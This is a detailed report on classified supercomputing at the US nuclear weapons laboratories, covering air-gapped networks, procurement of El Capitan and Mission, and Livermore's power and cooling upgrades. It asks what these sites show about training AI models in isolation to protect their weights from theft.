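# Classified supercomputers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories as a precedent for isolated AI training

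## The weapons laboratories, their computers and what isolation means there

Three national laboratories design and maintain the nuclear weapons of the United States: Lawrence Livermore (LLNL) in California, Los Alamos (LANL) in New Mexico, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. People in the field call them the tri-labs. They own some of the world's largest computers and use them to simulate nuclear weapons on networks with no connection to the internet. The largest of these machines, Livermore's El Capitan, headed the public TOP500 ranking of supercomputers from November 2024. A Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place in June 2026 (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*). El Capitan was still second in November 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*).

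The laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons, and private contractors manage them. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program pays for the weapons computers and for the weapons codes, which are the large software packages that calculate what happens inside a warhead.

### Why the end of testing created a demand for computers

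Livermore's designers had used computers since the laboratory's founding in 1952, but until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, they could also resolve doubts by exploding a device underground. *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who ran Livermore's ASC program in succession from 2002, describes what followed. Designers had expected to replace each weapon after about 25 years, but with the Cold War over, the existing weapons had to last much longer. Their materials age, and engineers replace old components with new ones that may differ slightly. Someone then has to judge whether the weapon would still work, and can no longer find out directly by exploding one.

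The government responded with stockpile stewardship, which uses simulations, checked against smaller experiments, to keep the weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests. NNSA (2024) dates both the program and the computing effort that became ASC to 1995.

The laboratories started from a weak position. Livermore's computing center had shrunk from 225 staff in 1989 to 132 in 1992. Dave Nowak, the first head of the new computing program, showed the laboratory's managers a slide that ranked Livermore's computing capability slightly below Finland's. The program aimed to run a first three-dimensional simulation of a whole weapon within ten years, on a machine capable of 100 trillion operations a second. Livermore reached that goal in 2005. But according to McCoy and colleagues, three-dimensional simulation fine enough for everyday design and assessment took about 15 more years. Livermore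 first demonstrated it around 2019 on a machine named Sierra, and McCoy and colleagues expected it to become standard practice only on El Capitan.

Much of this demand for computing power comes from the way the work grows with resolution. These simulations divide space into cells and time into steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. In many methods the time step must also be halved, so doubling the resolution takes sixteen times as much computation.

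The halt to nuclear testing is a policy that a president could reverse. In the autumn of 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear testing and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify the order. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists agreed other countries would follow a full American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The Nevada experiment that NNSA (2026) announced in September 2026 used only chemical explosives.

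### Restricted Data, clearances and need-to-know

A weapon simulation takes a weapon's design as input and produces a description of how that weapon performs. The input and output files are therefore both secret, and the computer has to be secure enough to hold them.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a separate category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except for what the government has since declassified. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should. This matters for computers because a program can produce Restricted Data that no person has yet looked at.

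Access to Restricted Data requires both a clearance and a need-to-know. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets. DOE's higher clearance, Q, permits access to Restricted Data at every level up to Top Secret. Its lower clearance, L, covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, though it also covers some other information up to Secret. Weapons simulation usually involves Secret Restricted Data, which requires a Q. Need-to-know means that a cleared person gets only the information that a particular job requires. DOE's order on nuclear weapon data requires both conditions, and a breach of its security provisions can bring a civil penalty under the Act. On a shared computer, the clearance lets a person onto the network, where need-to-know limits which files they can open.

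### Three arrangements that people call isolated

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and less protected ones. The definition doesn't specify how large the protected system is, which causes a good deal of confusion about "air-gapped" supercomputers. At least three different arrangements are called air-gapped.

**A machine with no external connection** is used only from its own terminals, and people carry everything in and out on disk or tape. This suits a single workstation. None of the large laboratory machines works this way, because a supercomputer with many users depends on storage systems, archives and login terminals outside its own cabinets.

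In **a closed network within one site**, many computers, their storage and the terminals in people's offices connect only to one another. Livermore's classified computing center follows this basic design.

Encrypted links join the closed networks at the weapons sites. Equipment at the edge of each site encrypts traffic before it leaves and decrypts it on arrival, so an eavesdropper on the line between sites picks up only scrambled data. NNSA switched on such a system, the Enterprise Secure Network, in 2008. It had been in development since 2000 and cost $60 million, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear agency debuts highly secure network* (2008). NNSA described it as a computing environment based in Nevada, covering all its facilities, for exchanging classified data. DOE's *Nuclear Security Enterprise (NSE)* lists those facilities as the three laboratories, NNSA's headquarters and field offices,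 and five production and test sites from Nevada to South Carolina. *The NNSA Enterprise Secure Network* (Brown 2011), a talk by a Sandia engineer, listed new sites and gateways to other networks among the planned additions. In June 2026 NNSA announced a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services, partly to connect the agency's scattered sites (NNSA 2026).

Livermore's classified machines combine the second arrangement with the third. LLNL's *Access Prerequisites* describes how users at Los Alamos, Sandia and other DOE sites can log in to the classified side from their own sites if they have an account and a connection to the right network. El Capitan is air-gapped from the internet and from Livermore's own unclassified machines, but people outside the building can still reach it.

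This difference affects the risk of theft. Stealing from a machine with no connections requires physical access or help from someone who has it. On a closed site network, a thief could also work through any account holder or terminal on the site. Where encrypted links join several sites, a weakness at one may affect the others. All three arrangements shut out an attacker who has only an internet connection, which is a large gain, but they differ greatly in how many people and devices they leave inside.

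### Livermore's network zones

Livermore is the best-documented example of how a laboratory separates classified from unclassified computing. It divides its computing center into an Open Computing Facility for unclassified work and a Secure Computing Facility for classified work, and describes the secure facility as physically isolated from the open one. In the chapters that follow, "open side" and "classified side" refer to these two facilities.

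The open side is itself divided into zones. Most of its machines are in the Collaboration Zone, and users can reach most of those from the public internet with a password token. This zone may hold unclassified information that the government controls, including export-restricted technical data, but not two sensitive kinds of unclassified material, one about nuclear facilities and materials and the other about naval propulsion. Those go in the Restricted Zone, a smaller group of machines that users reach through a virtual private network or an equivalent tri-lab network. The Infrastructure Zone contains storage that both zones share. Access between the zones is deliberately asymmetric, and LLNL's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones* forbids any login from a Collaboration Zone machine to a Restricted Zone machine.

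Livermore made this split so that it could do more work with outside partners, including foreign nationals from countries that the government treats as sensitive, according to the notice that announced the zones. The laboratory took its unclassified supercomputers off its general office network and dropped the requirement for a private network connection on most of them. To make this looser access possible, it moved a few clusters with restricted files into a tighter zone behind a separate gateway.

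The Secure Computing Facility may hold information up to Secret Restricted Data, but not Top Secret material. This includes two of the "Sigma" categories, which are numbered classes of weapon data that require further authorization. Livermore lists one small cluster, Pinot, on a separate network for secret information outside the Restricted Data category. It also keeps shared offices with workstations for both networks, for users who have no classified connection in their own offices.

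Livermore also uses the same hardware design in different zones. El Capitan, on the classified side, has two smaller counterparts, Tuolumne in the Collaboration Zone and the still smaller RZAdams in the Restricted Zone. Sierra had counterparts in the same two zones. This gives users much the same working environment in every zone, but it requires extra hardware. Tuolumne and RZAdams together have about 12% of El Capitan's peak speed. Isolation doesn't account for all of that extra capacity, since Tuolumne is also used for a great deal of unclassified science.

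Classified machines account for 88% of the total peak speed of LLNL's computing center, according to its *Livermore Computing Systems Summary*, which predates Sierra's retirement.

### The main machines

The table lists the machines that come up again in later chapters. Speeds are in petaflop/s, or million billion arithmetic operations a second, and 1,000 petaflop/s is one exaflop/s. All speeds are for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers (FP64), the format normally used in physics simulation.

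| Machine | Laboratory | In service | Peak speed (petaflop/s, FP64) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012–2020 | 20.1 | Classified, after an unclassified start |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018–2025 | 125.6 | Classified, after an unclassified start |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024– | 2,793 | Classified, after testing on the open side |
| Crossroads | Los Alamos | 2023– | about 40 | Classified |
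| Venado | Los Alamos | 2024– | about 130 | Unclassified until 2025, classified since |
| Mission | Los Alamos | planned, 2027–28 | not announced | Classified |
| Vision | Los Alamos | planned, 2027–28 | not announced | Unclassified |

Sequoia's figures come from HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned Making Room for El Capitan* (2020), and El Capitan's speed comes from LLNL's *Reference Systems*. Gonsiorowski (2025) notified users of Sierra's retirement in *LC User Meeting*. The speeds for Crossroads and Venado are the theoretical peaks in the TOP500 list. Sandia has no entry because NNSA puts its largest machines at the other two laboratories.

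Peak speed is what a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time, which doesn't happen in real programs. The TOP500 ranks machines by their measured speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a very large set of linear equations. El Capitan's first result was 1,742 petaflop/s, a little over 60% of its peak.

The number format can mislead far more than the gap between peak and measured speed. In 64-bit arithmetic, Venado has about a twentieth of El Capitan's speed, but its makers announced it as a machine of 10 exaflop/s of "AI performance", well above El Capitan's 64-bit speed. The 10 exaflop/s figure is for 8-bit numbers, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer*, and a chip can do many more operations a second on short numbers than on long ones.

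Mission will replace Crossroads and run only classified work, while Vision will serve unclassified research. LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory announces 2 new supercomputers* (2025) gave 2027 as the expected date for both to be in operation. LANL's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (summer 2026) gave 2027 and 2028 for their full deployment.

### Why AI security brings people to these sites

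A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. These are stored as files, and a thief who copies them gets the product of an enormous investment without repeating it. People who worry that a foreign intelligence service might do this have proposed training the most capable models on isolated computers. The weapons laboratories are the natural place to look for a precedent, because they have spent decades guarding files that foreign states badly want, on computers near the top of the world ranking, while large numbers of scientists kept using those computers. NNSA (2025) reported that one of the laboratories' machines, Venado, was running OpenAI's reasoning models for researchers at all three laboratories after its move to a classified network. However, running a finished model is a much smaller undertaking than training a new one, and a machine built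 for physics may be a poor guide to a cluster built for AI. Do these sites show that an organization can do very large computing in isolation, and how much expense, delay and inconvenience does isolation add?

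## Buying the machine: specifications, contracts and lead times

El Capitan took almost seven years to get from a request for proposals to classified work. Livermore spent much of that time waiting for processors that did not exist when it ordered the machine, and preparing its software to run on them. Secrecy explains little of the schedule's length.

### Who signs and who pays

The federal government pays for the weapons laboratories' computers, but the companies that run the laboratories buy them. The buyer is Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC (LLNS) at Livermore and Triad National Security, LLC at Los Alamos. LLNS buys under its own procurement policies, which must be consistent with its prime contract with NNSA, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Information No. HPC-007* (2025). Coghlan and Bland's *Acquisition of the next generation Leadership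 Systems* (2014) describes the arrangement behind such purchases, in which each laboratory negotiates and manages the contract for its own machine. Announcements tend to obscure this. For example, the Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) names NNSA as the signatory for El Capitan.

NNSA releases money to these companies in instalments by modifying their contracts. Under NNSA's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024), a company may spend only what NNSA has authorized so far, and must warn the government in writing if it expects to exceed an estimate by 10%. The president's 2025 budget request for ASC operations was $879.5 million. El Capitan's $600 million price is about two-thirds of that request, which has to fund the whole program for a year, including the weapons codes and the people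 who write them.

### From mission need to a request for proposals

A purchase starts with a mission need, a job that the existing machines can't do. Livermore's director, Bill Goldstein, explained the need for El Capitan at its announcement in August 2019, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. He said the country would have to redesign and remanufacture virtually every component of its aging weapons, which would require routine three-dimensional simulation. He expected El Capitan to run calculations ten times faster than Sierra on average.

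The buyer then issues a request for information, asking companies what they will be able to sell and when. This commits neither side to a deal. LLNS warned the companies it approached in 2025 that it might never buy and that they would answer at their own expense. In February 2017, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a DOE science laboratory in Tennessee, issued the request that preceded El Capitan. That request covered computers for 2021 to 2024, according to the procurement notice in SAM Daily (2017).

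Livermore, a weapons laboratory, buys its largest machines jointly with Oak Ridge and Argonne, whose supercomputers serve unclassified science. Their partnership is called CORAL, the Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore. Its first round of purchases produced Sierra at Livermore and Summit at Oak Ridge. The second, CORAL-2, produced El Capitan at Livermore and Frontier at Oak Ridge.

Before asking for bids, a laboratory may publish draft requirements so that companies can object to them. Los Alamos posted a draft for its coming machine, Mission, in September 2023, about a year before the final version, and invited comments. Because the requirements describe a machine several years away, specifying too much may rule out the best design or force a company to promise something it can't deliver.

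CORAL's answer in its first round was to make very few requirements mandatory and to state most of them as targets. A bid that missed a target could still win. Coghlan and Bland, who led the computing projects at Argonne and Oak Ridge, listed the main ones:

- a peak speed of at least 100 petaflop/s
- 4 petabytes of memory
- no more than 20 megawatts of power
- at least six days, on average, between failures that interrupt a program and need a person to fix them

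The buyers cared more about speed on real programs than about any of these hardware figures. They wanted large scientific calculations to run four to eight times faster than on existing machines.

A weapons laboratory's real programs are secret, and most of a vendor's engineers have no clearance to see them, so CORAL used a set of benchmark codes instead. Most were "mini-apps", short programs that imitate the computational pattern of a much larger code, and the laboratories put the documentation on a public website. A mini-app might imitate the way particles scatter through a material, for example, without containing anything about a warhead. Bidders could then predict and tune performance without seeing a classified file, though the results were useful only to the extent that the benchmarks behaved like the real programs.

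The CORAL-2 request for proposals went out on 9 April 2018. UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge, managed it for all three laboratories, and DOE's Office of Science and NNSA shared the cost. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018) gave a range of $400 million to $600 million per machine, for at least two machines and possibly a third. No funding was available for any of the machines when the request appeared, according to Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018).

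### Choosing a vendor and paying it to finish the design

In the first CORAL round, eight teams of ten specialists read the bids for three weeks and then met for two days to assess them. Los Alamos or Sandia supplied one member of each team, because their staff would also use Livermore's machine. A smaller group of managers, technical leaders and purchasing staff then picked the pair of proposals that together offered the best value. The group gave the most weight to predicted performance on the benchmark programs, but also considered price, schedule, risk and the supplier's condition.

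Livermore chose Cray to build El Capitan. Cray was a long-established supercomputer maker that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) was then buying. The Next Platform heard there were perhaps four bids. Goldstein called the selection "a bang for the buck kind of evaluation".

About $100 million of the $600 million went to non-recurring engineering, the work a vendor does once, before delivery, to adapt a planned product to the buyer's needs. In CORAL's model, this work has its own contract, tied to the contract for building the machine. Both sides first agree on performance targets they think the engineering can achieve. After seeing the results, the laboratory decides whether to go ahead, and if it does, the targets become binding. The laboratory can therefore withdraw before it pays for thousands of processors, and the vendor does not have to guarantee the speed of a chip before it exists.

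Livermore waited even longer to choose the processors. The 2019 contract set the system design and a speed of more than 1.5 exaflop/s but did not specify the processors, an approach Livermore called "late binding". If a chip turned out slower than expected, Cray could add more chips. Livermore chose AMD processors in March 2020. AnandTech's *El Capitan Supercomputer Detailed* reported that the laboratory attributed part of a rise in the machine's expected performance to late binding, which had let it choose from newer hardware.

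The contract was still risky because in 2019 AMD had almost none of the market for data-center accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in such a machine, and its compiler was new. Sandia News' *Stewardship beats spectatorship* likens the contract to a promissory note, since the laboratories were buying chips that existed only in AMD's plans.

### Early machines, delivery and acceptance

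While waiting for El Capitan, the laboratories prepared their codes on small early machines. Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan* lists five that Livermore had been installing and testing since 2021. Programmers from all three weapons laboratories moved their codes to three generations of AMD chips, from the MI60 to the MI300A that El Capitan uses, and reported what broke. On the first of these machines, parts of Sandia's codes repeatedly crashed AMD's compiler. AMD then sent out new software almost every week for long stretches, and each time Sandia had to rebuild and recheck about five million lines of code. When test versions of the MI300A arrived in December 2023, Sandia's codes ran on the first day.

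The laboratories use much of the long lead time to adapt their software to the new kind of processor. That software has taken decades to write and can't be adapted in a few months. The laboratories would have had to do this work whether or not the machine was going behind an air gap.

HPE delivered El Capitan's compute hardware in the spring of 2024, and Livermore accepted the machine that October. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists the acceptance benchmarks, which include programs for cosmology, molecular dynamics, fluid flow and climate, along with a neural network. HPE could therefore prove that it had met its contract before the machine held any classified data. El Capitan moved to the classified side in March 2025.

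The table sets these dates beside those of Mission, the classified machine that Los Alamos is buying now.

| Step | El Capitan | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| First public document | February 2017 (request for information) | September 2023 (draft requirements) |
| Request for proposals | April 2018 | September 2024 |
| Prime contractor announced | August 2019 | October 2025 |
| Processor supplier announced | March 2020 | October 2025 |
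| Main delivery | March–May 2024 | planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Acceptance | October 2024 | planned for August or September 2027 |
| Classified use | March 2025 | planned for 2027 |

El Capitan entered classified use just over eight years after the request for information, six years and eleven months after the request for proposals, and about five years and seven months after the contract. Isolation plainly adds work only in the last five months, between acceptance and the move to classified use.

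The machine's delivery and the start of classified work were also both well over a year late. In August 2019 the department expected delivery in late 2022, and The Next Platform reported that classified work would begin by the end of 2023. The processor probably caused much of the delay, because even the test versions of the MI300A arrived a year after the whole machine was due.

The $600 million price excludes the nearly $100 million Livermore spent on power and cooling for the building. It also excludes the Exascale Computing Project, a separate software effort that DOE ran for its whole generation of exascale machines. insideHPC's *DOE Issues RFP for Exascale Supercomputers* (2018) put that project's funding at $320 million for 2018 alone.

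### Buying ordinary hardware with unclassified partners

Livermore buys mostly commercial hardware for its classified supercomputers and makes much of the purchase public. Cray offered to supply custom processors given enough notice, but Rob Neely, who led application development for the laboratory, said the aim was to use standard commercial parts because they cost less. El Capitan runs a version of Linux that the laboratories build from Red Hat's commercial product, and its smaller unclassified counterparts use the same hardware. El Capitan's isolation therefore comes from the building, the network and the rules for using it. This suggests that an isolated AI cluster could use the same accelerators as an ordinary one.

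Buying jointly helps because companies answer one request instead of three, the laboratories pool their research money and specialists, and vendors hear the same thing from every laboratory. Coghlan and Bland also valued having two different designs in the first round, so that a laboratory could switch to the other if one failed badly. They give no figure for how much joint buying saves. The Next Platform described Frontier's deal, which included its own engineering money, as nearly the same as El Capitan's, so the partners still paid for engineering on each machine.

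By the second round, DOE was less protected against problems with any one supplier. Cray won all three of DOE's exascale machines, and AMD supplied the processors for two of them. HPE, which now owns Cray, will also build Mission.

### What this means for trust in the supply chain

Using commercial parts has mixed effects on security. Many other customers run the same processors and may find faults that a single laboratory would miss, and Livermore can examine identical hardware on its unclassified side. But a flaw deliberately hidden in every chip of a given model, or in the manufacturer's preinstalled software, would also enter the classified machine. The air gap would make it hard for hidden code to send secrets out, but would not stop it from corrupting a calculation or disabling the machine.

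Joint public purchasing also gives foreign intelligence services early notice of a machine's suppliers. News reports in March 2020 named the companies that would supply the computer and its processors, four years before the hardware arrived. A foreign service would have had time to look for weak points among those companies' subcontractors.

Purchasing documents show some of the screening. In its 2025 request for information, LLNS asked companies whether they had a facility clearance, the government's approval to handle classified information, and whether they employed cleared staff. Companies could reply without either, and LLNS welcomed foreign companies. UT-Battelle's notice for a much smaller computer at Oak Ridge, listed in BidNet Direct's *High Performance Computer*, required compliance with the Trade Agreements Act, which limits federal buyers to products from the United States and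 approved countries. It also required encryption that meets a federal standard.

These measures deal with who the supplier is and where the product comes from. To find out whether somebody tampered with a particular board in transit, the laboratory must separately inspect the hardware and check its firmware. An AI company with an isolated cluster would have the same problem, probably with more parts to check and some of the same suppliers.

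### Mission, Vision and Livermore's next center

Los Alamos is moving faster with Mission than Livermore did with El Capitan. An early timeline had Los Alamos requesting proposals in March 2024. It did so six months late, on 3 September, but kept its delivery and acceptance dates. If those dates hold, Mission will go from request to acceptance in three years, compared with six and a half for El Capitan. Part of the difference may come from choosing a processor family that its maker was already about to sell widely. But El Capitan also took a good deal longer than planned.

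HPE is the prime contractor for both Mission and its unclassified companion, Vision. Both machines will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which combines Vera general-purpose processors with Rubin accelerators. HPE (2025) described the pair as part of a $370 million DOE investment. NNSA (2026) said in July that a first Vera server would reach Los Alamos that summer for testing. ExecutiveGov interpreted the agency's deployment dates as 2027 for Mission and 2028 for Vision. Los Alamos intends to run very large AI models alongside its simulations on Mission, so the weapons program is now buying a type of machine that AI companies also want, to use on a classified network.

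In its plans for 2029 and 2030, Livermore wants to stop buying entire integrated systems. Gamblin, de Supinski and colleagues (2024), in *HPC Center of the Future*, write that these systems operate largely on their own and are hard to upgrade piece by piece. They propose separate contracts for simulation hardware, AI hardware, storage, networking and computers for permanent online services. Livermore would join the parts itself, using open-source software. They want to pay vendors for research first, and expect to install most of the equipment between late 2028 and 2031, starting with one large purchase.

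LLNS followed this draft with its request for information in June 2025. In the security section of *RFI Technical Considerations*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says it wants to borrow methods from commercial cloud companies so that users with different permissions can share the same hardware, with software keeping them apart. Although the plan is meant to make everything else flexible, the laboratory still expects an air gap between classified and unclassified work and does not trust software to separate them.

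### How the pace compares with new accelerators

Between CORAL-2's request for proposals and El Capitan's first classified work, Nvidia released three new generations of data-center accelerator: Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell. A buyer who had fixed the choice of chip in 2018 would have received outdated hardware, but the project avoided this by committing to a chip later. Test versions of the MI300A reached the project in December 2023, and the finished machine was doing classified work fifteen months later. Those fifteen months are a fairer measure of how far behind the latest hardware a classified machine starts out than the whole period since the request for proposals. They amount to less than one generation at Nvidia's recent pace of about two years each, and any site would have spent some of that time on installation and testing.

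The larger difference between the laboratories' needs and an AI company's comes after delivery. Livermore's flagship machines entered service in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and each was meant to run for years on essentially its original processors. Physicists can accept that, because a simulation that ran well last year is still useful this year. By the end of such a machine's life, though, a company trying to train the world's most capable AI model would be competing against rivals with chips two or three generations newer. The laboratories' six-year replacement cycle owes more to annual budgets, the years it takes to adapt old codes and the habit of buying a whole machine at once than to the air gap, which doesn't require it. A company with more money and newer software could buy isolated hardware more often, but it would have to check each new purchase and move it behind the air gap.

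## Power, cooling and floor space at Livermore

Livermore had to prepare a building for El Capitan before it knew the machine's design. NNSA's *Supplement Analysis of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Final Site-wide Environmental Impact* (2017), which reviewed the environmental effects of the extra power and cooling, dates from four months before the request for proposals and more than two years before the laboratory chose a processor. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Cooling exascale Lawrence Livermore plans two exascale supercomputers totaling 85MW*, the upgrade team therefore asked the major vendors how much their future machines would weigh and how much power and cooling they would need. It used the answers to set targets of 85 megawatts of electricity, 28,000 tons of cooling and about 20,000 square feet of floor.

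### Seven times the power on the same floor

El Capitan is in Building 453, which opened in 2004, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The computer floor is still 48,000 square feet, but Livermore has increased the building's power and cooling capacity several times.

| Period | Electricity (megawatts) | Cooling (tons) | Equivalent heat (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
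| At opening | 12 | 6,800 | 24 |
| About 2012, with Sequoia | 30 | 7,200 | 25 |
| Before the exascale project | 45 | 10,000 | 35 |
| Since 2022 | 85 | 28,000 | 98 |

The first row comes from Data Center Dynamics and the second from LLNL's fact sheet *Terascale Simulation Facility*. NNSA (2022) gives both electrical figures for the exascale project, and LLNL gives both cooling figures.

A ton of cooling removes heat at about 3.5 kilowatts, the rate needed to melt a ton of ice in a day. The last column of the table converts tons at that rate. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so power and cooling capacity have to grow together. On these figures, the building could supply 45 megawatts of power before the project but remove only about 35 megawatts of heat. Cooling was the tighter limit, which helps explain why the project nearly tripled cooling capacity while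 less than doubling power.

### From the grid to the basement

Livermore gets its electricity through the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power mainly from dams. A substation outside the site lowers the voltage from 230,000 to 115,000 for the laboratory's own lines. The project added a second substation next to Building 453 to lower it to 13,800, and transformers in the basement to lower it to 480.

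Engineers keep the voltage high for as much of the route as possible because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. The project's extra 40 megawatts takes about 200 amperes at 115,000 volts but about 48,000 amperes at 480 volts. Carrying that much current any distance would require a huge amount of copper. Even with the last transformers directly below the machine, El Capitan needed 32 miles of power cable, according to LLNL's *El Cap Fun Facts*.

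Burns & McDonnell, the project's design firm, describes the new substation in *Increasing Reliability for Federal Government High Performance Computing Operation*. It has two large transformers, and a new line connects it to the existing substation about 3,000 feet away. Two parallel feeds keep the computing center powered if one line fails, but they share a single set of poles, so a fallen pole could presumably take out both. A shortage of poles nearly delayed the project. Several needed replacing, and Livermore had to get new ones from a nearby utility.

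Livermore's existing grid connection was a great advantage. The substation outside the site could already deliver about 450 megawatts, several times what the whole laboratory used, so the project only had to extend lines and add transformers inside the site. A developer starting on an empty site would have to obtain a grid connection first, and the largest AI campuses need far more power than Livermore does.

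### Warm water and a stronger floor

In 2012 the building still relied heavily on air cooling, with fans that could move 2.7 million cubic feet a minute. Sequoia also had a liquid loop that could remove up to 9.6 megawatts of heat. El Capitan uses liquid cooling throughout. A reporter who walked among its racks for ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* found the machine very quiet.

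Two separate loops of water remove the heat. Filtered water circulates through the computer in a closed loop of stainless steel pipe. In a heat exchanger, it passes its heat through metal plates to water in an open loop. Pumps send the open loop's water to cooling towers, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The new plant has six sets of towers, pumps and heat exchangers, including one spare, so workers can repair one set while the machine runs at full power.

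Water enters El Capitan at 86°F (30°C). Sierra's cooling system already allowed water at up to 32°C, according to Mission Critical's *Mission Super Critical Cooling Accomplished*. For much of the year, towers can cool water to such temperatures by evaporation, which saves the electricity that refrigeration would use. El Capitan's cooling system still includes chillers, according to an LLNL summary.

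But evaporation uses a lot of water. NNSA expected the new tower to need about 110 million gallons a year. The laboratory had used an average of 241 million a year during the drought of 2012 to 2016. Its water comes partly from the Hetch Hetchy aqueduct, which also supplies San Francisco, and partly from a local water agency. LLNL's figure of 5 to 9 million gallons a day for El Capitan refers to water circulating through the machine, while the tower consumes only about 0.3 million gallons a day.

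El Capitan is on an upper floor and weighs 1.3 million pounds with its storage and supporting equipment. ServeTheHome put each rack at roughly 9,000 pounds. The old floor could bear 250 pounds per square foot, so a rack that heavy would have needed 36 square feet to itself. The project strengthened the beams and foundations under part of the floor to carry 500 pounds per square foot, which halves that area. Livermore is also prone to earthquakes, so racks, pipes and transformers need anchors against sideways shaking. NNSA's analysis gives the floor load but no design for the anchors.

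### What the project cost and how long it took

The Exascale Computing Facility Modernization, as NNSA called this work, took almost four and a half years from environmental review to completion.

- **December 2017:** NNSA concludes that the project needs no further environmental study.
- **November 2018:** Burns & McDonnell announces its design contract. Congress has approved $23 million for the project's 2019 budget, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Kansas City Company Gets Livermore Design Contract to Support Future Exascale Computers* (2018).
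- **January 2019:** The laboratory looks for builders to add 40 megawatts and 18,000 tons of cooling, in a notice listed as HigherGov's *Exascale Computer Facility Modernization* (2019).
- **June 2020:** Construction is under way, as LLNL's *Exascale Computing Facility Modernization* (2020) announces. The pandemic has forced the laboratory to cancel the ceremony.
- **May 2022:** NNSA approves completion.

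Auten and Epperly report that the project finished on time and under its $100 million budget, which was about a sixth of El Capitan's price. It therefore cost at most $2.5 million per added megawatt, including the cooling and the stronger floor. The cost was low partly because Livermore already had a building, a grid connection and a water supply.

The building did not cause El Capitan's delay. It was ready several months before the delivery date the department had announced in 2019, and about two years before the main hardware arrived. Livermore had some use for the new capacity in the meantime, because it had been connecting its small early machines since 2021.

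### How much power El Capitan uses

Published figures for El Capitan's power range from about 29 to 35 megawatts because some are for the Linpack benchmark and others are for peak power. TOP500 (2026) lists 29.7 megawatts, measured during the benchmark. Lockwood's reference page on the machine, *El Capitan*, gives about 30 megawatts for the benchmark and a peak of 34.8. A building has to be designed for the higher figure because its power supply must meet the machine's peak demand.

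A machine's efficiency is its benchmark speed divided by the power it uses, given here in gigaflops (billions of operations a second) per watt. The table compares El Capitan's successive results with Sierra's entry in earlier TOP500 lists.

| Machine and list | Linpack speed (petaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 94.6 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| El Capitan, November 2024 | 1,742 | 29.6 | 58.9 |
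| El Capitan, June 2025 | 1,742 | 28.9 | 60.3 |
| El Capitan, 2026 | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 |

The power for the two earlier El Capitan entries can be calculated from the speed and efficiency reported in TOP500's *No. 1 since November 2024* and insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). The latest result also includes an 88th cabinet of processors, and it was still current in TOP500's November list (2026).

El Capitan is therefore about 19 times as fast as Sierra on this benchmark and uses four times the power. At Sierra's efficiency, the same speed would have taken about 142 megawatts, far more than Building 453 could supply. Livermore was counting on better chips when it sized the building, but it could not be sure how much better they would be. Aurora, an exascale machine at Argonne from the same period, uses 38.7 megawatts to reach a little over half of El Capitan's speed. At Aurora's efficiency, El Capitan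 would have needed about 69 megawatts. The new supply could have covered that but left little for the other machines in the building.

NNSA's 2017 forecast of average consumption is less useful, because its figure for Building 453 may be an average for the whole laboratory. It put the building's average demand at 49 megawatts, or about 429,000 megawatt-hours a year. But the same document predicted only 432,000 megawatt-hours for the entire laboratory, which would leave almost nothing for the rest of the site.

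### Why two generations have to run at once

A laboratory that can't stop its weapons work has to keep the old machine running until the new one can take over. Sierra therefore stayed in service until after El Capitan moved to the classified side. Users also need time on both machines to move their files and check that their programs still give the same answers.

Livermore's old 45-megawatt electrical supply would have been too small to run El Capitan and Sierra alongside its other systems. El Capitan at its peak and Sierra at its benchmark power draw about 42 megawatts combined. El Capitan's two smaller counterparts would add about 4 more if their power is proportional to their speed. That total exceeds the old limit even without storage and all the other clusters. The old cooling system would have reached its limit at an even lower load.

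The next overlap between machines will be larger, and Livermore designed for it. The 85 megawatts were meant for two exascale machines, according to Data Center Dynamics, and NNSA expected the existing computer rooms to serve at least two more generations. When El Capitan draws its peak power, about 50 megawatts remain for its successor and everything else. Livermore's system software lead, Trent D'Hooge, said the laboratory's choice of operating system would let it run El Capitan for at least ten years. The machine could therefore run for several years alongside the next center's equipment, which is due from late 2028.

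Any computing center that has to avoid interruptions needs some of this extra capacity. Isolation adds to the need, because a new machine draws full power during months of testing on the open side, when it can't take over any classified work from the old one.

### Construction inside the fence

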